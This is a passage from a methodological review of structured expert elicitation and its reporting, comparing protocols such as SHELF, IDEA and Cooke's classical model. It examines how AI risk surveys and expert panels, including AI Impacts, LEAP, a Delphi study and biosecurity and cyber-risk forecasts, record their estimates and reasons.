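Reviews in several fields have found poor reporting. *A systematic review of transparency in the methods of expert knowledge use* (Drescher and Edwards, 2018) has the largest sample. It checked 296 publications on forest ecology and management from 1990 to 2016 against 15 criteria for reporting how researchers had used expert knowledge. Only three of the criteria were covered by more than half of the publications. According to a University of Waterloo press release, *Environment researchers propose new guidelines for more transparency*, just 10% of the studies reported on two thirds of the criteria.

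Later publications did better overall and on four of the criteria. But the sample included many ways of using expert knowledge, so it does not show how well teams using SHELF, IDEA or the classical model report their work. A publication can also mention a topic without giving enough detail to repeat the method.

Health care has similar problems. Soares and colleagues cite a review by van Hest and colleagues of 25 company submissions that NICE appraised between October 2018 and April 2019. Expert elicitation was used in 23 of them, and experts' opinions informed 173 values in the companies' models. Only four of the 23 gave specific details of the method, such as a questionnaire or transcript. Experts usually gave their opinions through advisory boards, informal consultations or surveys, so many of these exercises would not count as structured.

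A formal protocol does not guarantee a full report. Forsyth et al. found that ten survival elicitations lacked technical detail, and all ten were structured.

A newer review, *Expert opinion in decision-making* (Uttley, Falzon, Latimer and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of methods, from informal conversations with individuals to structured elicitation. It examines 23 studies of how researchers use expert opinion in health technology assessment, the evaluation of treatments for health services. The rigour and reporting of the methods varied considerably. Uttley and colleagues propose a preliminary framework, INTEGRITY, which covers psychological and social influences on experts as well as methods and reporting. They accept informal consultation for low-stakes exploratory work but want teams to consider formal protocols when a major policy or spending decision needs numbers.

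| Review | Sample | Main finding on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Drescher and Edwards | 296 publications on forests | Only 3 of 15 criteria covered by more than half of the publications |
| van Hest and colleagues | 23 NICE submissions that used elicitation | Specific details of the method in 4 |
| Forsyth et al. | 10 structured elicitations of survival | Considerable lack of technical detail |
| Uttley and colleagues | 23 studies of expert opinion in health technology assessment | Considerable variation in transparency |

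The teams may have elicited judgments well despite these findings. A company may have a complete record in a confidential appendix, and a researcher may have followed a protocol carefully but described it in one sentence. However, an outside reader can hardly distinguish a careful exercise that was poorly reported from a careless one.

Drescher and Edwards wrote their reporting guidelines as questions so that researchers could use them to design a study as well as to describe it. Using them at the design stage matters because a team cannot later publish comments it did not save or reconstruct first estimates that experts overwrote. Drescher and Edwards also urge journal editors and reviewers to demand the same openness about expert knowledge as about other data.

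### When the record is complete but the number is wrong

A full record lets a critic dispute a particular assumption instead of just distrusting the result, but it cannot guarantee that the result is right. Suppose a jar contains 250 marbles, and a panel estimates 180 from a photograph that makes the jar look smaller than it is. The panel publishes the photograph, its question, every expert's answer and reasons, and the formula for the average. An auditor could reproduce the figure of 180 exactly, and a sceptic who suspected the photograph could examine it, but the records would not show how many marbles the jar contains.

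Good documentation might do harm if readers mistake it for evidence of accuracy. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, argue that people have more confidence in a safety estimate when it comes from experts, from several people or from a formal technique, and ask whether its validity increases as much. They conclude that suitable elicitation techniques can improve judgments, but that expert opinion plausibly deserves special weight only where people understand the local causes well. People often lack that understanding of major accidents, which are too rare for past statistics to be a good guide.

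An auditor can sometimes find signs of inaccuracy without knowing the true answer. Rae and Alexander point out that experts who disagree widely cannot all be accurate. The four dispersion experts in the section on rationales gave medians from 3 to 34 for the same concentration, so at least some of them must have been far from the truth. A team that published only the combined distribution would have hidden this disagreement. An auditor can learn less from close agreement, because a mistaken dossier can mislead a whole panel.

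Whether a complete and honest record is enough depends on how the estimate will be used. Rae and Alexander distinguish between risk assessments that only explain how people reached a decision and those presented as describing a real risk. Such a record may be enough for the first kind. But an engineer who uses the probability of a leak to decide how thick to build a wall also needs that probability to be about right.

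## Whether shared evidence and written reasons improve accuracy

In a structured protocol, experts may read evidence that is new to them, write down reasons they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and hear what their colleagues think. Accurate estimates alone do not show which of these steps helped. Researchers have tested the steps separately to some extent, but the tests vary greatly in quality.

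### Writing down reasons

The best-known experiment on written reasons tested general knowledge, not expert forecasts. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked paid volunteers questions such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. After ten such questions, they answered ten more, but this time they had to list every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rate the strength of each reason, before choosing.

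In the ordinary format, the 68 people in the analysis gave an average probability of 72.0%, but 62.9% of their answers were right, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. When they listed reasons, their average probability was 69.7% and 66.9% of their answers were right, which reduced their overconfidence to 2.8 points. More correct answers accounted for 4.0 points of this 6.3-point reduction, although the increase in correct answers could have been due to chance.

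A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, compared different kinds of reasons. Each person answered 30 ordinary questions. For 30 more, they chose an answer and wrote one or two reasons before giving a probability. In the table, the calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the share of correct answers, so lower is better.

| Reasons written | People analysed | Overconfidence without and with reasons | Calibration error without and with reasons |
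|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One contradicting it | 55 | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons made almost no difference, probably because people already think of them when they judge an answer. Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contradicting reasons helped, because the improvement in calibration was statistically significant only in the group that wrote contradicting reasons alone. But calibration error fell by 0.006 both in that group and in the group that wrote one reason of each kind, so the experiment is weak evidence that a contradicting reason works better alone than alongside a supporting one. Many volunteers found the task unnatural. The analysis left out 11 people who wrote mostly supporting reasons despite the instructions,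 though the result held when they were included.

The timing of the reasons seemed not to matter. Koriat and colleagues had another 44 volunteers write a reason for each of the two answers before choosing one, and the volunteers' calibration did not improve. Some may have silently picked an answer before writing the reasons. An expert who drafts a rationale before giving any numbers could do the same.

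If experts behave like these volunteers, asking them to explain an estimate will do little to improve its accuracy, because they will mostly write down the supporting reasons they already had in mind. A team that wants more accurate estimates should also ask why each estimate might be wrong. IDEA facilitators do this by asking what could make the true value high or low, and SHELF facilitators by testing the plausible limits. The classical model's instructions for rationales don't require experts to give any reasons against their own answers.

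Later research gives more support to the claim that people neglect alternatives than to the remedy of asking them why they might be wrong. *Known Unknowns* (2015) cites many studies in which people concentrated on evidence for a favoured hypothesis and neglected the alternatives. But in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers made predictions about their own cases, and asking some of them for reasons why they might miss their goals did not improve their calibration. Predicting the outcome of a case is closer to expert forecasting than answering quiz questions is, although people who are trying to win may be unusually reluctant to lower their hopes.

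### Hearing other people's reasons

IDEA is well suited to studying discussion because participants give private estimates before and after they discuss a question. In 2018, Victoria Hemming, Terry Walshe and three colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*. They asked 76 people with varying levels of expertise to predict 14 physical and biological outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef, and randomly assigned them to eight groups that worked remotely. When the predictions were compared with the true values, group averages almost always scored better than individual members, and both individuals and groups improved in the second round.

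The advantage of averaging does not depend on discussion. The individuals could also have improved between rounds even if the reasons they read were worthless. Suppose three people estimate 10, 20 and 60 when the truth is 24. If each moves halfway towards the group average of 30, their estimates become 20, 25 and 45, and the average error falls from 18 to about 9. Each person has learned only the other two estimates, and the group average is still 30. An improvement in the group average is therefore better evidence than individual improvement that people exchanged useful information.

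The reef groups' averages improved, but the reasons were only one possible cause. Participants also had more time to think, and the discussion cleared up ambiguous wording. All eight groups followed the full protocol, so the study had no comparison group that saw the numbers without the reasons, or that simply answered twice.

Hanea and colleagues similarly conclude from several IDEA studies that discussion can improve individual judgments and usually improves group ones. Experts tend to stay close to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them. This limits the damage a persuasive but mistaken colleague can do, but also how much an expert with a poor first estimate can gain.

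The repliCATS project used IDEA to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues reported one test in *Predicting and Reasoning about Replicability Using Structured Groups* (2023). Five groups of five people judged 25 findings and classified 84% of them correctly, equivalent to 21 of the 25. With so few findings, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

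Participants who used a wider range of reasons also made more accurate predictions. This correlation is some of the most direct evidence linking recorded reasons to accuracy, but it doesn't show that writing more reasons improves predictions. Someone who knows a field well can both think of more reasons and predict better, so requiring a less knowledgeable person to list more reasons might not make their predictions more accurate.

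### Adding evidence

To test a dossier directly, researchers would give it to a random half of the experts and compare both halves' answers with the truth. Nobody seems to have run such a trial for any of the three protocols. Suitable experts are scarce, and an expert who has read the evidence cannot forget it and judge the same question again.

A language model can answer the same question afresh with different evidence. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave models the roles of experts, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Panels of five estimated how often AI agents succeeded at computer security tasks in three published benchmarks. The researchers hid one result at a time and showed the panel the others, with or without the names of the agents and the benchmark. The table gives the correlation between the panels' estimates and the true success rates.

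| Benchmark | Numbers only | Agents named and benchmark described |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

Most of the improvement came from naming the agents. Describing the benchmark without naming them made very little difference, so the useful information was what distinguished one agent from another.

The negative correlations probably exaggerate the improvement. A panel that sees only the other agents' success rates may guess their average. If 20 agents' success rates add up to *T*, the average without an agent whose rate is *x* is (*T* − *x*)/19, which is lowest for the best agent. Such guesses correlate negatively with the true rates simply because the panel lacks information about the agent. The errors are easier to interpret. On Cybench, guessing the average missed by 20 percentage points, while fully informed panels using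 the two leading models in the study missed by less than 5.

This experiment shows that relevant evidence can improve estimates under a Delphi-style procedure, but not how much a dossier would help people. A model given an agent's name can draw on what it learned about that agent in training, whereas a dossier is most useful when it contains something the expert did not know. People may also anchor on an irrelevant figure, tire of a long document or favour their own research. Although the central estimates improved, the panelists' plausible ranges were unreliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

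Evidence can also change an estimate without anyone being able to tell whether it has become more accurate. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of future sea-level rise with newer observations, one model's medians fell by 11% to 28%, but the true values won't be known for decades or centuries.

Written reasons helped in a different way on a question about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the model panelists multiplied the two to get $165,000 per attack, but the question was about the size of the payment when a victim does pay. The researchers found the misunderstanding by reading the panelists' written reasons, restated the question and got answers much closer to those of a human panel.

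However, a rationale is unlikely to explain an estimate fully. Lorenz and Fritz had a model label the human and machine rationales from that study with 11 patterns of reasoning, such as starting from a baseline or pointing to a technical limit. After they controlled for the panel and the question, the patterns accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the estimates. The labels are coarse, and two people can cite the same technical limit but disagree about how much it matters.

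### Comparing whole protocols

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) tested both protocols on the same three specialists, who were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The specialists received an evidence dossier, privately answered ten seed questions in their own time, then met and agreed on a SHELF distribution for each question. The researchers calculated the other combinations from the private answers. For each question, they set the classical model's weights using the answers to the other nine.

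| Measure | SHELF | Classical model | Equal weights | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 18.8 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

SHELF had the best results on two of the three measures, and the classical model had the best result on the other. The squared error isn't adjusted for the units of each question, so questions with large numerical answers dominate it. The logarithmic score depends on how much probability density a distribution gave to the true value. If the scores are totals for the ten questions, SHELF's distributions gave the true value about 15% more density per question than the classical model's did, which is a modest advantage in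 a study with three experts.

The comparison was also uneven. The SHELF figures came after experts had considered every question a second time, while the other combinations used only the first answers. Cooke has separately argued that leaving out one seed question at a time is biased against the classical model. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's score, which gives the expert more influence on that question.

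Every method started with the same dossier, so the test could not measure the dossier's effect. It did show a limit of discussion, which can correct one member's mistake but is less likely to correct an error that everyone shares. On two of the ten questions, all three experts and all three combinations overestimated the answer.

Hanea and colleagues welcomed this study in 2021 but called its results very preliminary. They also noted the lack of a large comparison of protocols, and nobody appears to have published one since.

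### Testing experts against known answers

Cooke instead measures accuracy directly with seed variables, whatever the experts read or wrote. Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities and three of the true values fall outside them. A well-calibrated expert would miss three or more about 7% of the time. The chance of five or more misses is only 0.2%, so bad luck would not be a convincing explanation for that result.

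Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, analysed 33 classical-model studies from 2006 to March 2015. Only 87 of the 322 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. All were established in their fields, so a strong reputation is a poor substitute for testing calibration.

The analysts also need to know whether weighting experts by these scores works on questions they did not use to set the weights. In *cross-validation*, they split a study's seed questions into two sets, calculate the weights from one and score the combined distribution on the other. Making one set larger makes the other smaller, and the analysts need enough questions in the first to tell good experts from lucky ones and enough in the second to do the same for combinations.

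When the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 31 of the 33 studies. Under cross-validation, performance weights scored better in 26. If each study were a fair coin toss between the two methods, performance weights would come out ahead in 26 or more studies less than once in a thousand times. Cooke designed the model and helped to analyse it, but other researchers can repeat the analysis on the published data from the older studies.

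Performance weights may also improve central estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several methods with a plain average of the experts' medians. Using the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 58%, compared with 29% for the median of the equally weighted distribution. Part of the gain therefore came from asking for and combining whole distributions, which needs no seed variables.

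Performance weights have a less consistent advantage in calibration alone. Hanea and Nane examined 63 studies with at least ten seed variables, without cross-validation. Performance weights were clearly better calibrated in 51% of the studies and clearly worse in 8%, with no clear difference in the other 41%. They more consistently produced narrower distributions.

Individual scores are also unreliable when there are few seed questions. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, but most of the 33 studies had ten seed questions. Ten questions can be enough to detect severe overconfidence, but not to rank two reasonably good experts.

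Teams can combine this test with discussion. Hemming shows how to add the classical model's performance weights to an IDEA elicitation, so that a group can exchange reasons and also be tested on questions with known answers.

### When seed variables do not resemble the target

Cross-validation uses one set of seed questions to predict performance on another, so it does not show that seed scores predict performance on the questions a study was commissioned to answer. Testing whether they do requires the true answers to those questions, which analysts later obtained in only two of the 45 older studies and none of the 33 newer ones.

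Weighting experts by their performance can improve calibration considerably, as it did in a study of the Great Lakes of North America that Colson and Cooke describe. Nine experts estimated the damage done by invasive species that had arrived on ships. They also answered 13 seed questions about figures that official reports had not yet published, such as the weight of fish landed in 2006 and spending on sport fishing. On these questions, the equally weighted combination of their answers had a calibration score of 0.044. The performance-weighted combination, which gave all the weight to two experts, scored 0.928.

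Many of the 41 target questions concerned what the lakes would have been like if ships had never brought in the invasive species, so the answers can never be checked against reported figures. Someone who estimates the current catch well must understand fishing in the lakes, but may still be wrong about how the food web would have developed without those species.

Analysts can reduce the gap by choosing seed questions carefully. Colson and Cooke rule out almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and the scores do not predict performance in the expert's own field. Hanea and Nane recommend asking seed and target questions in the same format. They mention two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depended on each other, so skill at one task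 may not carry over even to a closely related one.

Analysts have less choice of questions when an event is unprecedented. Hanea and Nane give the example of a parasite, *Bonamia ostreae*, in a species of oyster where it had not occurred before. The analysts had no data on that combination, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. A high score on those questions would show that an expert can judge uncertainty about oyster disease, but not whether the new infection will behave like either of the others. A reader would have to look for the expert's argument on that point in the rationale.

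## What AI risk surveys and expert panels record

Catastrophic harm from AI has not happened, so forecasts of it, like the oyster forecasts, can only be tested with questions about something else. Readers therefore depend heavily on the record of how researchers obtained an estimate. The methods range from a 15-minute online questionnaire to two rounds of judgments with a discussion in between. Most research teams asked at least some experts for their reasons, but only some showed those reasons to the rest of the panel.

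### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 results. At about the same time, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon".

For the 2023 edition, the team invited everyone it could reach who had published the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The team offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague, so that views on AI risk would have less influence on who replied.

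Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Cause of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | People who answered | Median probability | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

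The three groups total 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents. Grace explains in the FAQ that some readers saw the size of one group and concluded that most people had skipped the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the first question, so a minority must have given much higher figures than the median.

Since 2016, the survey has included a more general question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

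Respondents received definitions but no evidence dossier. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which is nearly identical to the later one, asks for respondents' "current best guesses" and gives an estimated completion time of about 15 minutes. A few questions include background information, but the extinction questions include none. The question about when AI will learn the board game Go from as few games as a person, for example, notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself. The questionnaire also summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, but only to ask what respondents think of it.

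Many respondents therefore had to rely on what they could quickly recall. Only about 10% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. The median extinction estimate among those who had thought little or very little about the subject was also 5%, so people with hardly any preparation produced much the same median as the full sample. Grace uses this result to show that people worried about AI did not drive the headline figure.

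AI Impacts collected some reasons. In the 2022 questionnaire, two optional boxes follow nearly every group of questions, one for how the respondent interpreted the question and one for the considerations that mattered to the answer. According to the FAQ, only a random subset of respondents receives these open questions. The body of Grace and colleagues' paper analyses the numerical and multiple-choice answers, not the reasons.

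Grace noticed that a number of respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and lists this among the survey's main limitations, since nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. A random subset could be large enough to estimate that share, but the comment boxes are optional, so people who fill them in may have different concerns from people who leave them blank.

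Respondents answer once, without seeing anyone else's answers, and nobody can ask them to correct a mistake. In 2023, the team discarded 555 answers from 206 people who had given an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The discarded answers were about 3% of all answers on timing. An analyst in a classical-model interview or a SHELF facilitator would have pointed out the problem and obtained a usable judgment.

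Outsiders can check the survey's calculations unusually well. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and released the anonymised data with the full set of questions. The team also explains in the appendix how it handled answers of "never" to questions about how many years an advance would take. In 2023 it entered 100 million years, while in 2022 it had used the highest figure any other respondent gave.

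### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that cover what these groups believe about AI and why.

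The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its main result is a set of forecasts for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a probability of 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. Multiplying the two expert medians gives about 31% for an event by 2035, but this is only a rough guide because different experts may be at the median on each question.

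Forecasters in the same wave also considered a far more severe event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They considered it under a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
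|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the medians differ by a factor of more than 12. Readers can see this discrepancy because the institute published all six figures.

The scenarios partly serve as a case structure because they specify how capable forecasters should assume AI will be. Forecasters still had to judge how governments would respond. In their written rationales, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Studying how governments have reacted to earlier warnings could be a first step toward narrowing this disagreement.

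The institute often reports which side made an argument. On a question about when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system, forecasters who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold a model, while those who expected a late one argued that such restraint makes government action less necessary. This tells readers more than a SHELF summary that lists arguments without linking them to estimates, but less than a classical-model study that prints each expert's rationale beside their figures.

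That question also shows why exact definitions matter. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that this did not count because the question was about restricting a model's initial release, and Anthropic had already released both. With a looser definition, readers could have disagreed about whether the forecast had already come true.

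LEAP gives panellists some opportunity to update their views, but not in the way that IDEA does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth wave was the first to return to a question from an earlier one, wave one in summer 2025. A changed answer could reflect months of AI progress as easily as a colleague's argument. The institute's accounts of these two waves describe no discussion between panellists and no second estimate within a wave.

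An outsider has used the published questions to correct an error in how the institute described a result. LEAP had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The average prediction was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the scenario's probability. In November 2025, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the answers could not be converted into probabilities.

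For example, suppose every panellist was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest would choose something slower. The average prediction would be 23%, but every panellist would be sure that most of their colleagues would reject the rapid scenario. The institute changed the report to match the original question. The commenter could not have found the mistake from published rationales alone, without the wording of the question.

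### A three-round Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method of repeated anonymous questionnaires in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

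The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Experts estimated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each estimate comes from between 34 and 163 people, fewer than the 272 in the study's title.

For each risk, experts assigned probabilities adding up to 100% across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

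The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%, assuming that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12% in a second scenario, in which organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Every risk still had an average probability of at least 5% in that scenario.

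The experts received definitions of the risks and a guide to severity levels for ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and loss of privacy. These documents explained the task but, unlike a SHELF dossier, did not summarise the evidence for each risk. Saeri and colleagues first tested the severity scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. This test served the same purpose as a dry run in the classical model. It led the team to raise the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI-related risks might already cost more than $10 billion a year.

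However, the team left the upper limit for "severe" losses at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. An expert who expected such a loss had to choose one of them, so two experts with the same expectations could have answered differently.

The second scenario leaves even more unspecified. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that experts would anchor on a specific figure, such as a share of national income spent on safety. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. In the classical model, the analyst would have either specified the policies or told experts to allow for a range of them.

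Experts could add a written reason to each judgment. In the second and third rounds, they received charts of the group's answers, the anonymous comments and a summary, and could revise their figures. The team used language models to help summarise the comments, but panellists could also read the originals. One expert's reason could therefore influence another's final answer, which was impossible in the AI Impacts survey.

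To save time, the questionnaire was pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers. The IDEAcology platform instead requires experts to re-enter every figure and explain why they changed or kept it. Pre-filling probably helped keep 79% of the panel to the end of a very long survey. But an unchanged figure could mean that the expert had read the comments and rejected them, or that they had simply clicked through to the next page.

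The comments also showed that the question about harm to AI systems themselves, one of the 24 risks, did not work. The severity guide covered only harm to people, their institutions and their surroundings, and experts were told to adapt its section on human rights. Some explained in their comments that a low rating, which on its own would have looked like a clear verdict, reflected confusion about the question rather than a belief that the risk was unimportant. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers against taking its ratings at face value.

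The team has made all the study's data public, and a supplement contains more than 30 pages of excerpts from the experts' reasons. The article gives the final estimates but not how much they changed between rounds. Many panellists are named among its 188 authors, but the team removed identifying details from their answers. As under Cooke and Goossens's rules, readers can see who took part and where they work, but cannot tell whether someone with a commercial interest gave an unusual estimate.

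### Specialists and conditional forecasts

The big surveys cover extinction or catastrophe in general, and few people are experts in everything that might contribute to either. Other researchers have asked specialists about one kind of harm and stated the conditions much more precisely.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts included faculty from leading laboratories and researchers from think tanks, and 78% had doctorates. The median expert put the baseline probability at 0.3% a year.

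The institute then asked how this figure would change in each of 13 scenarios where AI had passed a particular test or given people a particular ability. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of specialists on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, and to 1.25% if AI greatly increased the number of non-experts able to do a difficult laboratory task. In the second scenario, the median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts thus expected the two measures together to remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

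A conditional forecast can remain useful after circumstances change. Most participants thought AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A reader who accepts the median expert's conditional forecast can therefore use 1.5% instead of 0.3% without waiting for a new panel.

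The mistake also worked like an accidental seed question, because it showed that most of these participants had underestimated the pace of AI progress, although they may have been much better at judging how an AI system with that ability would affect biological risk. The institute reported medians for the whole group without giving more weight to those who had expected faster progress.

The public summary describes the event, the results and the panel's make-up. It does not mention a shared evidence document, written reasons or a second round, so readers have to look elsewhere for the experts' reasons for expecting a fivefold increase.

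### Cyber risk and the IDEA protocol

Researchers have also applied IDEA to AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, describes how to use the protocol to supply numbers for models of harm. Each expert receives a background pack, writes a rationale for every estimate and gives a second estimate after discussion. The rationales go beyond the general comments that the IDEA guide tells teams to compile. Experts also give a confidence interval and the mode, the value they consider most likely. Asking for the mode removes the ambiguity in IDEA's "best guess".

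Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which other papers cite as Barrett and colleagues. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has four main parts: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

Suppose 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is 50 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If AI raised attempts per group to 12 and the success rate to 3%, the total would be $18 million. A critic who accepts the extra attempts but doubts the new success rate can replace 3% with 2% and get $12 million. A critic given only the $18 million total could not make that correction.

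Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each part of one of the nine models. They worked in two rounds, with a facilitated discussion of their main disagreements in between. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. Their estimates also varied more for more capable AI. An appendix summarises the reasons they gave.

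Panels of language models acting as experts estimated AI's effects for the other risk models. Lorenz and Fritz later tested this approach on questions with known answers. One human expert checked all the machine estimates for implausible values. For the attack that both human and language model panels assessed, the language models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of AI's effect on quantities were often smaller. Their ranges were also narrower, especially for the most capable AI. The narrower ranges are worrying where the human experts disagreed most, because nothing suggests that the language models' estimates were based on better evidence.

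Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree. An appendix lists the machine-estimated values, and the team planned to release the code for the simulated panels. Readers need these details to see that a group of human experts estimated AI's effects in only one of the nine models.

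*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study with a narrower question, followed the IDEA protocol. Researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that an imaginary AI model could solve in Cybench, a set of security exercises. The experts estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to that model would successfully develop and use malicious software. The researchers then repeated the question with harder tasks.

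The chosen task works like a fixed condition in a case structure. When a company releases a new model, analysts can find the hardest exercise it solves and look up the matching estimate. But two models that solve the same exercise may differ in other ways that matter to a criminal, and all models that solve every exercise get the same estimate.

These studies require much more of each expert than a questionnaire does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists the cost of formal elicitation among the obstacles, along with a shortage of people who understand both AI development and a particular area of risk. Participants wanted to find out whether language models could replace human experts, but some worried that the approach was new and lacked evidence of its validity.

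### The five main studies compared

The table gives the main features of each study. "LEAP" refers to the ninth wave.

| | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | Saeri and colleagues, Delphi | Forecasting Research Institute, biorisk | Murray and colleagues, cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,778 AI researchers | AI experts, superforecasters and the public; numbers not in the summary | 272 experts, with 34 to 163 judging the severity of each risk | 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters | 9 experts for one of nine models; simulated experts for the rest |
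| Main question | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks within five years | Chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | Effect of AI on the number, success and damage of cyberattacks |
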